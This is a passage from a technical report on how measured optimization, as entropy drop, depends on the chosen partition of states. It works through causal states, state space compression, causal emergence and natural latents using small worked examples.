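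Recording less can require more memory. An observer who records the full weather has three causal states and a statistical complexity of about 1.5 bits. An observer who records only snow has a statistical complexity of about 2.7 bits, because the forecast depends on how many days have passed since the last snowfall. This gives the second observer a good reason to record sun and rain too, based on how the weather changes rather than on personal preference.

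### How observed and causal partitions can differ

Shalizi and Moore distinguish four ways the observed cells can relate to the causal states, and give physical examples of three.

The observed cells may already be the causal states. For example, when an observer describes an ideal gas near equilibrium by its pressure, volume and temperature, knowing earlier readings would not improve the forecast. In such cases the statistical complexity equals the information that the macrovariables give about the microstate.

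The causal states can be finer than the observed cells, in which case forecasts depend on past observations. For example, how a piece of iron responds to a magnetic field depends on the fields it has experienced before. If we also measure its current magnetization, we no longer need that history. Usually many different variables could supply the missing information. Shalizi and Moore prove that all of the smallest sufficient additions are equally uncertain given the original readings, so the choice among them is a matter of convenience. For an ideal gas with known pressure and volume, the added variable can be either the temperature or the number of molecules.

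Disordered materials look like a counterexample because their memory is so long. Ordinary glass is brittle under a quick blow but flows under stresses that last long enough. *Spin glasses*, magnets whose atoms exert conflicting pulls on one another, respond differently to magnetic fields of different frequencies, across a range of sixteen orders of magnitude. Such a material can get stuck in a great many arrangements, separated by energy barriers of very different heights. Shalizi and Moore propose using the probability of each arrangement as a macrovariable. The present probabilities are then enough to forecast how they will change, without the material's history. This works in theory, but it requires an enormous number of macrovariables, and physicists can't simply read them off an instrument.

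The causal states may instead be coarser than the observed cells, if some distinctions between readings don't help predict the future. In a nematic liquid crystal, rod-shaped molecules line up along a common direction, and turning a rod end to end changes nothing. If an observer recorded the direction as an arrow, which way it pointed would be random, and treating opposite arrows as the same would make the forecasts no worse. In an extreme case, someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of ideal gas once a year. The gas mixes so thoroughly between readings that each one is useless for predicting the next. All histories then give the same forecast, so the causal partition has only one cell. The entropy on that partition can never change, so this observer would measure no optimization, whatever happened to the gas between readings.

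Finally, sometimes neither partition refines the other. Shalizi and Moore don't give a physical example, but the even process is a mathematical example. Partitioning by symbol groups the first and second 1s in a run together, while partitioning by causal state groups the second 1 with the 0.

A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. Its microstate predicts its own future perfectly, and researchers know both the microstate and the dynamics exactly, but they may still find it hard to say what the system will do. Shalizi and Moore argue that people come to understand these systems by discarding most of the detail and looking for larger variables with simple Markovian dynamics. For instance, researchers have derived the equations of fluid flow from simple rules for particles that hop between the points of a grid.

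### What the observer chooses

Shalizi and Moore call the choice of what to observe and predict subjective, because it depends on the observer's instruments and interests. Once that choice is made, the microscopic dynamics completely determine the causal states, so they call those states objective. Someone who wants to forecast the density at each point of a fluid will arrive at different causal states from someone who wants to forecast only the totals, which is why hydrodynamics and thermodynamics can coexist.

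Shalizi and Moore compare levels of description by the fraction of a state's information that bears on its own future. The internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon, at a fixed temperature and pressure, carries 33.3 bits, of which 28.9, or about 87%, are still useful a millisecond later. The microstate carries about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and they estimate that only half of these are still useful after a nanosecond. They say thermodynamics *emerges* from the microscopic description in the sense that it predicts itself more efficiently. The measure favours the energy over the microstate, but it could also favour a variable that nobody is interested in.

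Shalizi and Moore leave open some questions that matter for any claim to objectivity. Temperature is a useful macrovariable for almost every material, while the direction of alignment in a liquid crystal is useless for most other materials, and they say they don't know why. Their procedure improves a set of macrovariables, but it would work equally well from a less useful starting point.

### Measuring optimization on two bits

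The following original example applies the entropy-drop measure to partitions justified by causal states. A system has two independent bits, A and B. A is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. At each step, if A is 0, it becomes 1 with probability 1/2, and once it is 1 it stays 1. B starts at 0 and flips with probability 1/4 at each step.

After three steps, the probability that A is still 0 has fallen from 1/2 to 1/16, and A's entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.34, so an observer of A measures 0.66 bits of optimization. The probability that B is 1 has risen from 0 to 7/16, and B's entropy has risen from 0 to 0.99 bits, so an observer of B measures −0.99. Because the bits are independent, an observer of both measures the sum, −0.33.

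In this system, the next value of A depends only on A, and the next value of B depends only on B. Five of the fifteen partitions of its four microstates pass the lumpability test, so the test alone doesn't single out one as correct. One of the five, which may be less obvious, tracks both variables while A is 0 but ignores B once A becomes 1.

| Partition | Number of cells | Coarse-grained entropy at start | After three steps | Entropy drop |
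|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.34 | +0.66 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 |
| A, and B only while A is 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.34 | +0.16 |
| A and B | 4 | 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 |

The other ten partitions fail. For example, knowing only whether A and B are equal isn't enough to predict whether they will be equal next, because two 0s become unequal with probability 1/2 and two 1s with probability 1/4. The test narrows the choice of partition, but the remaining partitions still give positive, negative and zero measurements.

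Constructing the causal states doesn't remove any of the five partitions in the table, because each is already its own set of causal states for someone who records only its cells. This chain isn't stationary, since A drifts towards 1, but Shalizi and Moore extend the theory to processes like this one, in which a given history leads to the same forecast whenever it occurs. The entropy of the causal states can then change over time. In a stationary chain it would be constant, and the entropy drop would be zero on every partition. Causal states can therefore show optimization, in the entropy-drop sense, only while a process is still approaching stationarity.

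The dynamics could resolve some of the disagreement if B were slightly different. Suppose B flips with probability 1/2 at each step. B is then pure noise at this time step, and its present value doesn't help predict its next one, so its two values belong to the same causal state. Someone who records both bits will find that only A matters for prediction, and will measure an entropy drop of 0.66 bits on the causal states, the same as the observer of A.

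But it disappears suddenly. If B flips with probability 0.499, its two values give slightly different forecasts and remain separate causal states, so the observer of both bits measures about −0.34. A change of 0.001 in one probability changes the measurement by a full bit, much as the entropy of mixing in Jaynes's argument drops to zero only when two gases become exactly identical. Distinguishing 0.499 from 0.5 in a realistic experiment would take a very long record. Someone with limited data would probably merge the two values of B and report optimization, while someone with more data would separate them and report the opposite.

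In the original chain, an observer of both bits can also measure a loss, a gain or no change in joint entropy, depending on when they start and stop measuring. The joint entropy rises by 0.62 bits in the first step, as the shutter starts to swing, then falls by 0.30 bits over the next two. Eventually A is certainly 1 and B is completely random, so the joint entropy returns to its starting value of 1 bit.

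Even the observer of both bits does not have a complete description, because something must make the shutter move, and the door must lose its energy to something when it latches. If the description also included the air and the heat, so that the system was closed, its dynamics would be reversible, and every partition that passed the test exactly would show no optimization.

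## Choosing the scale with the best predictions or the strongest causation

Five partitions of the two-bit system pass, so a pass-or-fail test doesn't determine which one to use. Some researchers score every partition and keep the one that scores best. The score can reflect how efficiently a partition predicts something of interest, or how strongly its present cell determines the next one. With either kind of score, the best-scoring partition may show no optimization.

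### Trading accuracy against cost

Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, call their method *state space compression*. It starts from a model of how the microstates change and from choices that depend on the user's purpose. The user names an *observable* (the quantity to predict), a penalty for each possible error, and a weight for each future moment. The method then searches for a set of macrostates, a rule for how they change, and a rule for turning a macrostate into a prediction. The best combination has the lowest value of

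$$K = \kappa\,C + \alpha\,E,$$

where $E$ is the average penalty for errors and $C$ is the cost of running the simplified model, including the cost of measuring which macrostate the system starts in. The numbers $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are prices.

*A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016) points out that without the cost term, the microstates would always do at least as well as any other description. The cost term allows a much smaller description to score better. For a flock of a thousand birds, a microstate is 6,000 numbers, three for each bird's position and three for its velocity. Someone who wants to forecast only the flock's centre of mass might need just fifteen numbers, which describe the flock's position, momentum and overall shape.

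The best macrostate need not resemble the observable. In another of Wolpert and colleagues' examples, a wall slides slowly between two gases, and the user wants to know their temperatures and pressures. The wall's position is enough to calculate them, because the starting conditions are known.

In the two-bit system, the sign of the measurement can depend on what the user wants to predict. Someone who wants to forecast A has no reason to record B and measures a fall in entropy, while someone who wants to forecast B measures a rise. Wolpert and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, and say that whether a system counts as complex may depend on what one wants to predict.

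The best scale also depends on how much a user values prediction relative to storage. With causal states, the measured drop jumped when B's chance of flipping went from 0.499 to exactly 1/2. But at 0.499, knowing B now removes only about three millionths of a bit of uncertainty about the next B, which is hardly worth storing. Suppose a user forecasts one step ahead and stores a bit only if it removes at least a tenth of a bit of uncertainty. That user should stop storing B once its chance of flipping passes about 0.32, so the measured drop jumps there instead.

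### A reliable door closer

This method can hide a goal even when the goal is the observable, as an original example shows. Suppose a door with a spring closer is equally likely to be open or shut, and is always shut a minute later. A lamp beside it is equally likely to be on or off, and doesn't change. The measured entropy drops by 1 bit if we record the door, with or without the lamp, and by zero if we record only the lamp.

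Suppose someone wants to forecast, for every minute from now on, whether the door will be shut. The best partition puts all the microstates in one cell and always forecasts "shut". This forecast requires no computation and is never wrong, but with only one cell, a user who cares only about the door measures no optimization. Wolpert and colleagues note that we'd normally call such a forecast accurate, even though the macrostate contributes nothing to it.

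If the user gives most weight to the next few seconds, while the door is still swinging, the door's present position becomes worth recording and the entropy drop reappears. Whether the door closer seems to do anything can therefore depend on how the user weights future moments. This problem is worst for reliable optimizers, because the starting state matters least to a forecast when the outcome is always the same.

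### Effective information

The theory of *causal emergence*, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced in 2013, doesn't ask for an observable. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, scores a description by its *effective information*. Imagine setting a system to each of its $n$ states with equal probability and recording the next state. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of next states after setting state $i$, and let $\bar P$ be the average of these distributions. Then

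$$\text{EI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(P_i \,\|\, \bar P), \qquad D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence $D$ measures, in bits, how much one distribution differs from another. Effective information is therefore how much, on average, setting a particular state changes what happens next.

Suppose three of four states move at random among themselves, each with probability 1/3, and the fourth stays put. The average distribution $\bar P$ gives every state probability 1/4. For each of the three mixing states the divergence is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and for the fourth it is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is

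$$\frac{3 \times 0.415 + 2}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

If we merge the three mixing states, two cells remain, and each always leads to itself. The average distribution gives each cell probability 1/2, so both divergences are 1 bit and the effective information is also 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits higher than the effective information of the microstates. Hoel calls this kind of increase causal emergence.

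He explains the gain by comparing the system to a noisy communication channel, where setting a state sends a signal and the next state is the signal received. Using all four states as signals sends 2 bits per step but loses 1.19 to noise, while using only the two cells sends 1 bit and loses none.

The winning partition can change measured optimization. If the system starts in one of the mixing states, its fine-grained entropy rises from 0 to 1.58 bits at the first step. Its coarse-grained entropy on the two cells is 1.58 bits both before and after, so the coarse-grained measure shows no loss. The partition can also make a goal impossible to represent exactly. If the goal is one particular mixing state, reaching it scores 2 bits on the microstates. After the merger, that state is only part of a cell, and the smallest cell that contains it scores only 0.42 bits.

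### Two experiments

The gain from 0.81 bits to 1 bit comes from a change in how often someone sets the fourth state, not from the merging itself. The next state shows only whether the previous state was the fourth one, so the information that passes through the system depends only on that frequency.

| How the experimenter sets the system | Share of trials in the fourth state | Information, recording microstates | Information, recording two cells |
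|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for the four microstates | 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Equal chances for the two cells | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has the same number in both columns. Effective information for the microstates comes from the upper row and for the cells from the lower row, so the two values come from different experiments. One weights cells by size and the other counts each cell once, the same difference that gave conflicting readings of the rank measure. If the experiment stays the same, merging states can never add information.

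Hoel openly describes this change as a "warping" of the interventions and treats it as the way a coarse description makes better use of a system's capacity. He responds to the objection that the experimenter imposes the probabilities by saying that nature may also drive some systems in a pattern that suits a particular scale.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022) argue in *Causal Emergence* that the theory identifies emergence a system could exhibit, and that whether the system does exhibit it is an empirical question. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) similarly warns that a badly chosen intervention may reveal more about the probe than about the system. The paper's method spreads probability as evenly as possible over the microstates, subject to a constraint on the macrostate, but someone must still choose the constraint.

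Eberhardt and Lee also show that the theory can merge states with different effects. They compare this to the old medical category of total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipid that affect the heart differently, so raising it has no single effect. A small example constructed for this report shows the same problem. State a leads to a or b with probability 1/2 each. State b leads to a or b with probability 2/5 each and to c with probability 1/5, and c always stays at c. Merging a and b raises effective information from 0.73 to 0.76 bits, even though only b can lead to c in one step. The effect of setting the system to the merged state therefore depends on whether it is set to a or b.

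They also found that choosing the best partition and then running the merged model for two steps can give a different result from running the microstates for two steps and then choosing the best partition. The macrostates that "emerge" can therefore depend on how often the investigator measures the system.

### The 2025 revision

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges the criticism of equal-probability interventions and replaces effective information with a new score. The score is *determinism* (how certain the next state is, given the present one) plus *specificity* (how widely the effects spread over the available states) minus 1. When the interventions are equally likely, it equals effective information divided by its maximum, log₂ n for n states. The four-state example scores 0.41 before the merger and 1 after it.

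The theory also now uses a path of scales instead of picking one. The path goes from the microstates to the highest-scoring partition by successive mergers, and the theory assigns each step the gain it produces. Hoel considers relying on one path a limitation, since a system usually has many. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) instead computes the gains on a network of refinements.

The revision addresses much of the complaint about ambiguity. Hoel now discards any partition whose dynamics don't match those of the microstates, which is in effect the lumpability test. Merging a and b fails this test. For a partition that passes, merging states and then running the model for two steps gives the same result as running it first and then merging. The highest-scoring partition can still change with the step length.

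The answer to the complaint about different experiments is less complete. Hoel reports that gains also appear when both scales use the same observed probabilities, so the theory no longer depends on equal chances at each scale. The four-state example does show such a gain. If the fourth state receives 1/4 of the trials at both scales, the score rises from 0.41 to 0.81. But the information is 0.81 bits in both cases, and the score doubles because we divide by 2 bits for four states and by 1 bit for two cells. Carrying the same information with fewer states is a real advantage of the coarse description, but it counts as stronger causation only if we accept the division.

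One of Hoel's examples supports this reading. Eight states form two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its group. Effective information is 1 bit before and after merging each group into one macrostate, which Hoel regards as a failure to detect an obvious macroscale. Because the groups are equal in size, giving the macrostates equal chances also gives the microstates equal chances. The experiment is therefore the same at both scales, and the original measure shows no gain, but the revised score rises from 1/3 to 1.

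He still recommends equal probabilities at every scale. Otherwise, he argues, anyone judging the effect of a light switch on a bulb would have to weight the switch's positions by the number of atoms involved. The rule is sensible for someone who operates switches, but it makes the score depend on what was counted as one switch position before any measurement.

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, say that all the measures of causation they examine need some distribution over interventions. They discuss using the observed frequencies, equal probabilities, or small changes near the system's actual state. Replacing effective information with another of these measures therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a distribution.

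### Why convergence lowers the score

Optimization in the sense of Flint's funnel reduces effective information directly. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\text{EI} = \log_2 n - \text{fall in cell entropy} - \text{noise},$$

where the fall is over one step from equally likely cells, and the noise is the average uncertainty about the next cell given the present one. For a fixed number of cells and a fixed amount of noise, every additional bit of optimization on this measure removes a bit of effective information. Hoel calls the convergence of different states on the same outcome *degeneracy*, and describes it as a mark of attractor dynamics.

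A door that never moves has 1 bit of effective information. A door that closes with probability 1/2 each minute has 0.31 bits. A door that always closes has none, because its present position makes no difference to its next one. These scores are reasonable as measures of causation, but they are a poor guide to where optimization is happening.

With the lamp included, effective information is 1 bit both for the lamp alone and for the door and lamp together, so it can't be used to decide whether to track the door. The revised score is 1 for the lamp, which is the highest possible, 1/2 for both and 0 for the door, so maximizing it means leaving the door out. The lamp partition is Markovian, but it doesn't show the door closing.

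More generally, the cells of any partition with a perfect score only change places, so cell entropy can't fall. In a closed reversible system, the microstates already have a perfect score, and no coarser partition scores higher. The best-scoring scale is then the finest one, where the entropy drop is zero. Hoel accepts that causal emergence disappears in such a system, but considers such systems far removed from most scientific models.

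The two-bit system shows how unstable the choice of scale can be. The table omits the one-cell partition, whose revised score is zero divided by zero.

| Partition | Effective information | Revised score | Entropy drop after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| A, and B only while A is 0 | 0.31 | 0.20 | +0.16 |
| A | 0.31 | 0.31 | +0.66 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.99 |

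Effective information is highest for the observer of both bits, who measures a loss, while the revised score is highest for the observer of A, who measures a gain. Hoel also computes the revised score from *sufficiency* (the probability of the effect given the cause) and *necessity* (1 minus the probability of the effect when the system starts in some other state). In that version, A and B tie at 0.25, so choosing the highest score could give either +0.66 or −0.99 bits.

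## Natural latents: groupings that different observers would share

Choosing the highest-scoring partition can produce a tie between observers who measure opposite things. Another approach looks for groupings that different observers would reach independently. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis* that some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds will converge on them. "Tree" and "temperature" are plausible candidates. If the hypothesis is true, two observers who report different amounts of optimization may disagree only because one of them uses an unnatural grouping.

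The hypothesis is an empirical claim about minds, and the mathematics behind it is narrower. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an observer can be certain that one of their concepts will translate into another observer's terms, even if the two explain the world very differently. They have in mind humans and AI systems, as well as scientists who want their concepts to carry over when theories change.

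### Mediation and redundancy

A *latent* is a variable that an observer uses to explain observations without measuring it directly. Suppose the observations come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two distant regions of a gas. A latent $\Lambda$ *mediates* between the parts if they are independent once we know its value:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

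A latent is *redundant* if either part alone is enough to work out its value, so that

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

with probability 1 for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions.

A variable can meet one condition without the other. If you roll a die of unknown bias twice, the bias mediates between the rolls, but neither roll reveals it. In a photograph of a bicycle, small patches may each reveal the colour of the frame, but they may also share other things, such as the lighting, that the colour doesn't account for. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a variable that meets both conditions, at least approximately, is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable region gives nearly the same temperature, and distant regions have nothing else in common.

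A shuffled deck gives an exact example. Let $X_1$ be the order of the upper 26 cards and $X_2$ the order of the lower 26. The natural latent is the set of cards in the upper half, ignoring their order. Anyone who sees the upper half knows the set, and anyone who sees the lower half can work it out from the missing cards. Given the set, the orders of the two halves are independent.

### Why any mediator determines any redundant variable

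The central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts and another variable $R$ is redundant, then $\Lambda$ determines $R$. This is because the two parts are independent given any value of $\Lambda$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$, which both equal $R$, are independent too. If $R$ takes some value with probability $p$ given $\Lambda$, then both functions take that value with probability $p$, because they are always equal, and with probability $p^2$, because they are independent. So $p = p^2$, which means that $p$ is 0 or 1, and each value of $\Lambda$ allows only one value of $R$.

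Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each uses a latent that mediates between the two variables. If Alice's latent is also redundant, Bob's latent must determine it. In the deck example, Alice might keep track of the set of cards in the upper half, while Bob memorizes the upper half in order. Bob can calculate Alice's set from what he remembers. The theorem guarantees that he could calculate it from any latent that accounts for all the dependence between the halves.

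Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it is a natural latent. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ always mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, or he could use $X_2$. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two define the same partition, apart from their labels and any states with zero probability. This requires that the observers make the same predictions, use latents that mediate, and divide the observations into the same parts. The lumpability test did not guarantee such agreement, since five different partitions of the two-bit system passed it.

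A natural latent may also not exist. If a coin's bias is equally likely to have any value, two flips of it match with probability 2/3. Only a constant can be determined with certainty from either flip alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the flips tend to match. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when the parts satisfy some deterministic constraint and are otherwise independent. In the deck, the constraint is that no card can be in both halves.

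### Approximate latents and rare outcomes

Exact constraints are uncommon outside card games, so the theorem has an approximate version. Its errors are all in bits. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the mutual information that remains between the parts once we know $\Lambda$, and let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the uncertainty about $R$ that remains after seeing $X_1$ or $X_2$. Then

$$H(R \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

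To see why, split the left side into what $X_1$ reveals about $R$ and what it leaves uncertain:

$$H(R \mid \Lambda) = I(R; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(R \mid \Lambda, X_1).$$

The last term is at most $\varepsilon_1$. The information that $X_1$ shares with $R$ is no more than the information it shares with $R$ and $X_2$ together. That total is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + \varepsilon_2$, because $X_2$ contributes at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ and $R$ adds at most $\varepsilon_2$ more.

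Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The median of each batch shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, because the two medians usually agree unless the coin is close to fair. With 0.058 as the error for both batches, the theorem implies that the bias determines the first batch's median to within 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so its error is zero and the bound tightens to 0.058 bits.

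A latent need not define a partition. Even a long record of flips leaves some doubt about the coin's exact bias, so the bias doesn't assign each record to one cell. The forum version of *Natural Latents* first announced a proof that if a latent is only probabilistically related to the data but approximately meets the conditions, some function of the data does too. An update says that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem is still open. The same post says that the case where the conditions hold exactly is easy.

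Observers can also disagree widely about optimization when the average error is small. In an original example, two parts of a system each carry a copy of the same warning flag, which is up with probability one in a million, and have nothing else in common. The flag is an exact natural latent. A constant is very nearly a natural latent too, because it is perfectly redundant and leaves only 0.00002 bits of mutual information unexplained. Suppose Bob's partition records the flag and Alice's has a single cell. If a process reliably raises the flag, Bob measures about 20 bits of optimization and Alice measures 0.

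The error is tiny because it is an average weighted by how likely each outcome is by default, and the flag is almost never up. Measures of optimization assign the most bits to outcomes that almost never happen by default, which contribute least to that average. Two observers whose latents are nearly interchangeable for prediction can therefore disagree most about the strongest optimizers.

### Measuring on the shared partition

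When a natural latent is exact, we can group the states of either part by the latent's value and measure optimization on the groups. Suppose two people each paint a row of five squares, choosing green or purple at random for each, except that the second painter copies two squares from the first. The pictures share 2 bits, and each has 3 private bits. The colours of the two copied squares are a natural latent, and they divide the 32 possible versions of the first picture into four groups of eight.

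Someone then repaints the first picture so that all five squares are green. In full detail, the picture's entropy falls from 5 bits to 0. On the shared partition, the cell entropy falls from 2 bits to 0, but each cell holds eight pictures, so the coarse-grained entropy falls only from 5 bits to 3. The rank measure gives the same scores of 5 bits and 2 bits, because the all-green picture is one of 32 and its cell is one of four.

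| Squares that the process fixes | Every square recorded | Copied squares recorded |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 | 2 |
| The two copied squares | 2 | 2 |
| The three private squares | 3 | 0 |

The shared partition leaves out anything that belongs to only one picture. This is an advantage for prediction, since the private squares carry no information about the other picture. But a person may care a lot about a private detail, such as a signature, and adding it would count as no optimization on this partition.

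Repainting also changes which latent is natural. Before it, the pictures have two squares in common. Afterwards, the first picture is certain to be green and the second is as random as before, so seeing one gives no information about the other. The only natural latent is then a constant, which puts every picture in one cell, so the same repainting measures 0 bits. An observer using natural latents therefore has to specify whether the distribution before or after the process defines them. The earlier distribution seems better, since the aim is to compare the outcome with what would have happened by default, but the theorem doesn't require it.

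The natural partition can also miss goals that depend on how independent parts fit together. Suppose the parts of the four-digit lock are its first two dials and its last two. If the digits are random, the parts are independent and the natural latent is a constant. Opening the lock should score 13.3 bits, but the natural partition gives it 0 because neither pair of dials shows whether the lock is open. Many ordinary concepts have the same problem. You can't tell from any single atom that it is part of a dog, so "dog" isn't redundant across atoms. Wentworth agrees that requiring every part to reveal the latent is too strict here. He has suggested requiring only that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the dog, but he says the obvious way to formalize this fails.

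### Where to divide the world into parts

A natural latent is defined relative to a division into parts, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the observers can agree on one. An example with four bits shows how much depends on the choice of division. The bits $w$ and $x$ are always equal, as are $y$ and $z$, and the two pairs start out random and independent of each other. A process then sets all four bits to 0. For several divisions, the table gives the natural latent and the fall in entropy on the partition that the latent defines.

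| Parts | Natural latent | Entropy drop (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| $\{w,y\}$ and $\{x,z\}$ | The values of both pairs | 2 |
| $\{w\}$ and $\{x,y,z\}$ | The value of $w$ and $x$ | 1 |
| $\{w,x\}$ and $\{y,z\}$ | A constant | 0 |
| Four separate bits | None | – |

In the first row, each part contains a copy of everything in the other. In the third row, each part contains both copies of one value and no copy of the other, so the parts share no information. When each of the four bits is its own part, $w$ gives no information about $y$, so only a constant is redundant, and a constant can't explain why $w$ equals $x$. Observers who agree on every probability and follow the theory correctly can therefore measure 2 bits, 1 bit or 0 bits, or have no partition to measure with.

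The dealer's deck gives a larger difference. When the parts are the upper and lower halves, the natural partition has one cell for each set of 26 cards that the upper half could contain. "Reds on top" is one of those cells, so the dealer scores 48.8 bits. When the parts are the cards in odd positions and the cards in even positions, the natural latent is the set of cards in odd positions. No cell of this partition contains only orders with the reds on top. Putting the reds on top always places thirteen red cards in odd positions, so the best cover is every order with thirteen reds there. A shuffled deck lands in that cover about 22% of the time, which gives the dealer 2.2 bits.

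Wentworth defends a preferred division on the grounds that physics is local. Things mostly affect their neighbours, and an observer's senses take in one region at a time, so no observer would naturally start with a variable that mixes five distant patches of space. How an observer describes the inside of a region doesn't matter, because relabelling a part's states doesn't change the information they carry about other parts. Locality makes the upper and lower halves of the deck a more natural division than odd and even positions. It also rules out the third row of the table if $w$ and $y$ are in one place and $x$ and $z$ are in another.

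A natural latent depends on how the system is divided into parts, and some systems can reasonably be divided in more than one way. Physicists, for example, often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and the distances between its members, which mix the particles' positions. With two fair coins, if each coin is a part, the parts are independent and the natural latent is a constant. If the parts are instead the total number of heads and the number on the first coin minus the number on the second, each part reveals whether the coins match. The parts share no other information, so "match or no match" is a natural latent of 1 bit. Setting both coins to heads therefore scores 0 bits with the first choice of parts and 1 bit with the second.

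Locality also doesn't determine how large the parts should be. For a die of unknown bias rolled 1,000 times, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two parts, because their error bound grows with the number of parts and is much worse if each roll is treated separately. Bundling rolls is a sensible way to find a good latent, but it makes the division depend partly on which latent the investigator hopes to find.

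### Whether observers would converge

Observers who agree on the parts may still not care about what the parts share. One researcher raised this objection to Wentworth with the example of a gas. We can group the gas's microstates by pressure or by the position of a particular molecule. Knowing the pressure tells us almost nothing about where that molecule is, so an observer who cares only about the molecule seems to have no use for pressure.

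Wentworth replied that the observer would still need it. Collisions quickly amplify small errors in measuring the molecules, so nobody with realistic instruments can predict a molecule's position better than the pressure, volume and temperature allow. An observer can make only the distinctions that the available observations support, and in a gas those three variables keep everything in the observations that remains useful later. The other researcher pointed out that this makes the natural variables depend on the observer's senses, and Wentworth agreed.

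This answers the objection for forecasting, but measuring optimization is a different task. Suppose a device traps the chosen molecule in one cubic centimetre of a one-litre box. The default chance of finding it there is one in a thousand, so the device scores about 10 bits. The pressure hardly changes, so an observer who records only pressure would measure almost no optimization. The molecule's position was hopeless to forecast, but that doesn't make its capture any less improbable.

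Wentworth also argued that differences in senses and goals should matter less as minds become more capable. An agent may learn only late what its goal requires, as in a game whose players learn the winning condition halfway through. It therefore benefits from tracking anything that might prove useful and building instruments that detect what its senses miss. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves but now use both. The other researcher thought this plausible but wanted a quantitative argument, and observed that some agents might value things that no other agent has a reason to track. One could define a natural variable as one that serves observers well on average, but someone would have to choose a probability distribution over all possible observers.

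*Abstractions are not Natural*, a forum post, argues that systems converge on the same abstractions only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. With all those conditions added, it argues, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike. One of its thought experiments uses a game on a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white. One player wants the top half black and the bottom half white, while another wants the outer rim white and the inner square of sixteen pixels black. If memory limits stop them from storing a rule for every pixel, the post predicts that the first player will think in terms of halves and the second in terms of rim and centre.

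To measure optimization in this game, suppose each player records only the number of black pixels in each of their own two regions, and all boards are equally likely by default. The scores in bits are as follows.

| Board reached | Black pixels counted by half | Black pixels counted by rim and centre |
|---|---|---|
| Top half black, bottom half white | 36 | 4.9 |
| Rim white, centre black | 5.2 | 36 |

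Each player sees their own perfect board as a one-in-2^36 result and the other's as fairly ordinary. An observer who counts black pixels in all four overlaps of the regions would give both boards 36 bits. Natural latents give no reason to prefer any of these descriptions, because the pixels of a random board are independent, so groups of pixels have only a constant in common however the board is divided.

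In a reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth accepted that systems need mostly the same environment to converge but rejected the other conditions. He said that finding that systems with different goals and constraints don't converge would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. But the test counts only if the environment rewards general-purpose abilities and the systems acquire them, which isn't the case in the pixel game. He also expects the natural variables in an environment to form a discrete set, with weaker agents using different subsets of it.

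If he is right, highly capable observers would share a vocabulary and could understand what each other was measuring, but they would still have to choose which words to use. Someone who understands both halves and rims can report 36 bits or 5 bits for the same board, so a shared vocabulary makes it easier to explain a disagreement about bits but doesn't determine which count is right.

The evidence for convergence is mostly indirect. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they pick out the likely meanings before hearing the words. They add that researchers find human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks and can successfully merge separately trained networks, and that a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that different networks largely converge on common internal representations.

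These observations fit the hypothesis, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Humans chose what to photograph and wrote the text that the networks learn from, using cameras and categories suited to human senses. The networks could resemble each other, and us, because they were trained on the same human record. A better test would compare networks trained on data with little human selection, perhaps at very different physical scales. Even then, shared features of the networks' design could explain some of the similarity. The theorem assumes that both observers use natural latents, so it can't settle whether learning will produce them.

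In earlier versions of the theory, some of Wentworth's main results held only for infinitely many variables, and critics objected that they did not apply to windows or trees, of which there are finitely many. The 2025 theorem fixes this by covering two finite parts with explicit errors. Critics also suspected that a definition loose enough to admit "window" would admit many other concepts, and that a mind's training and goals would determine which of them it used. This worry remains, and the warning flag shows that a small error is enough to admit a very different partition.

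### Natural latents and causal states

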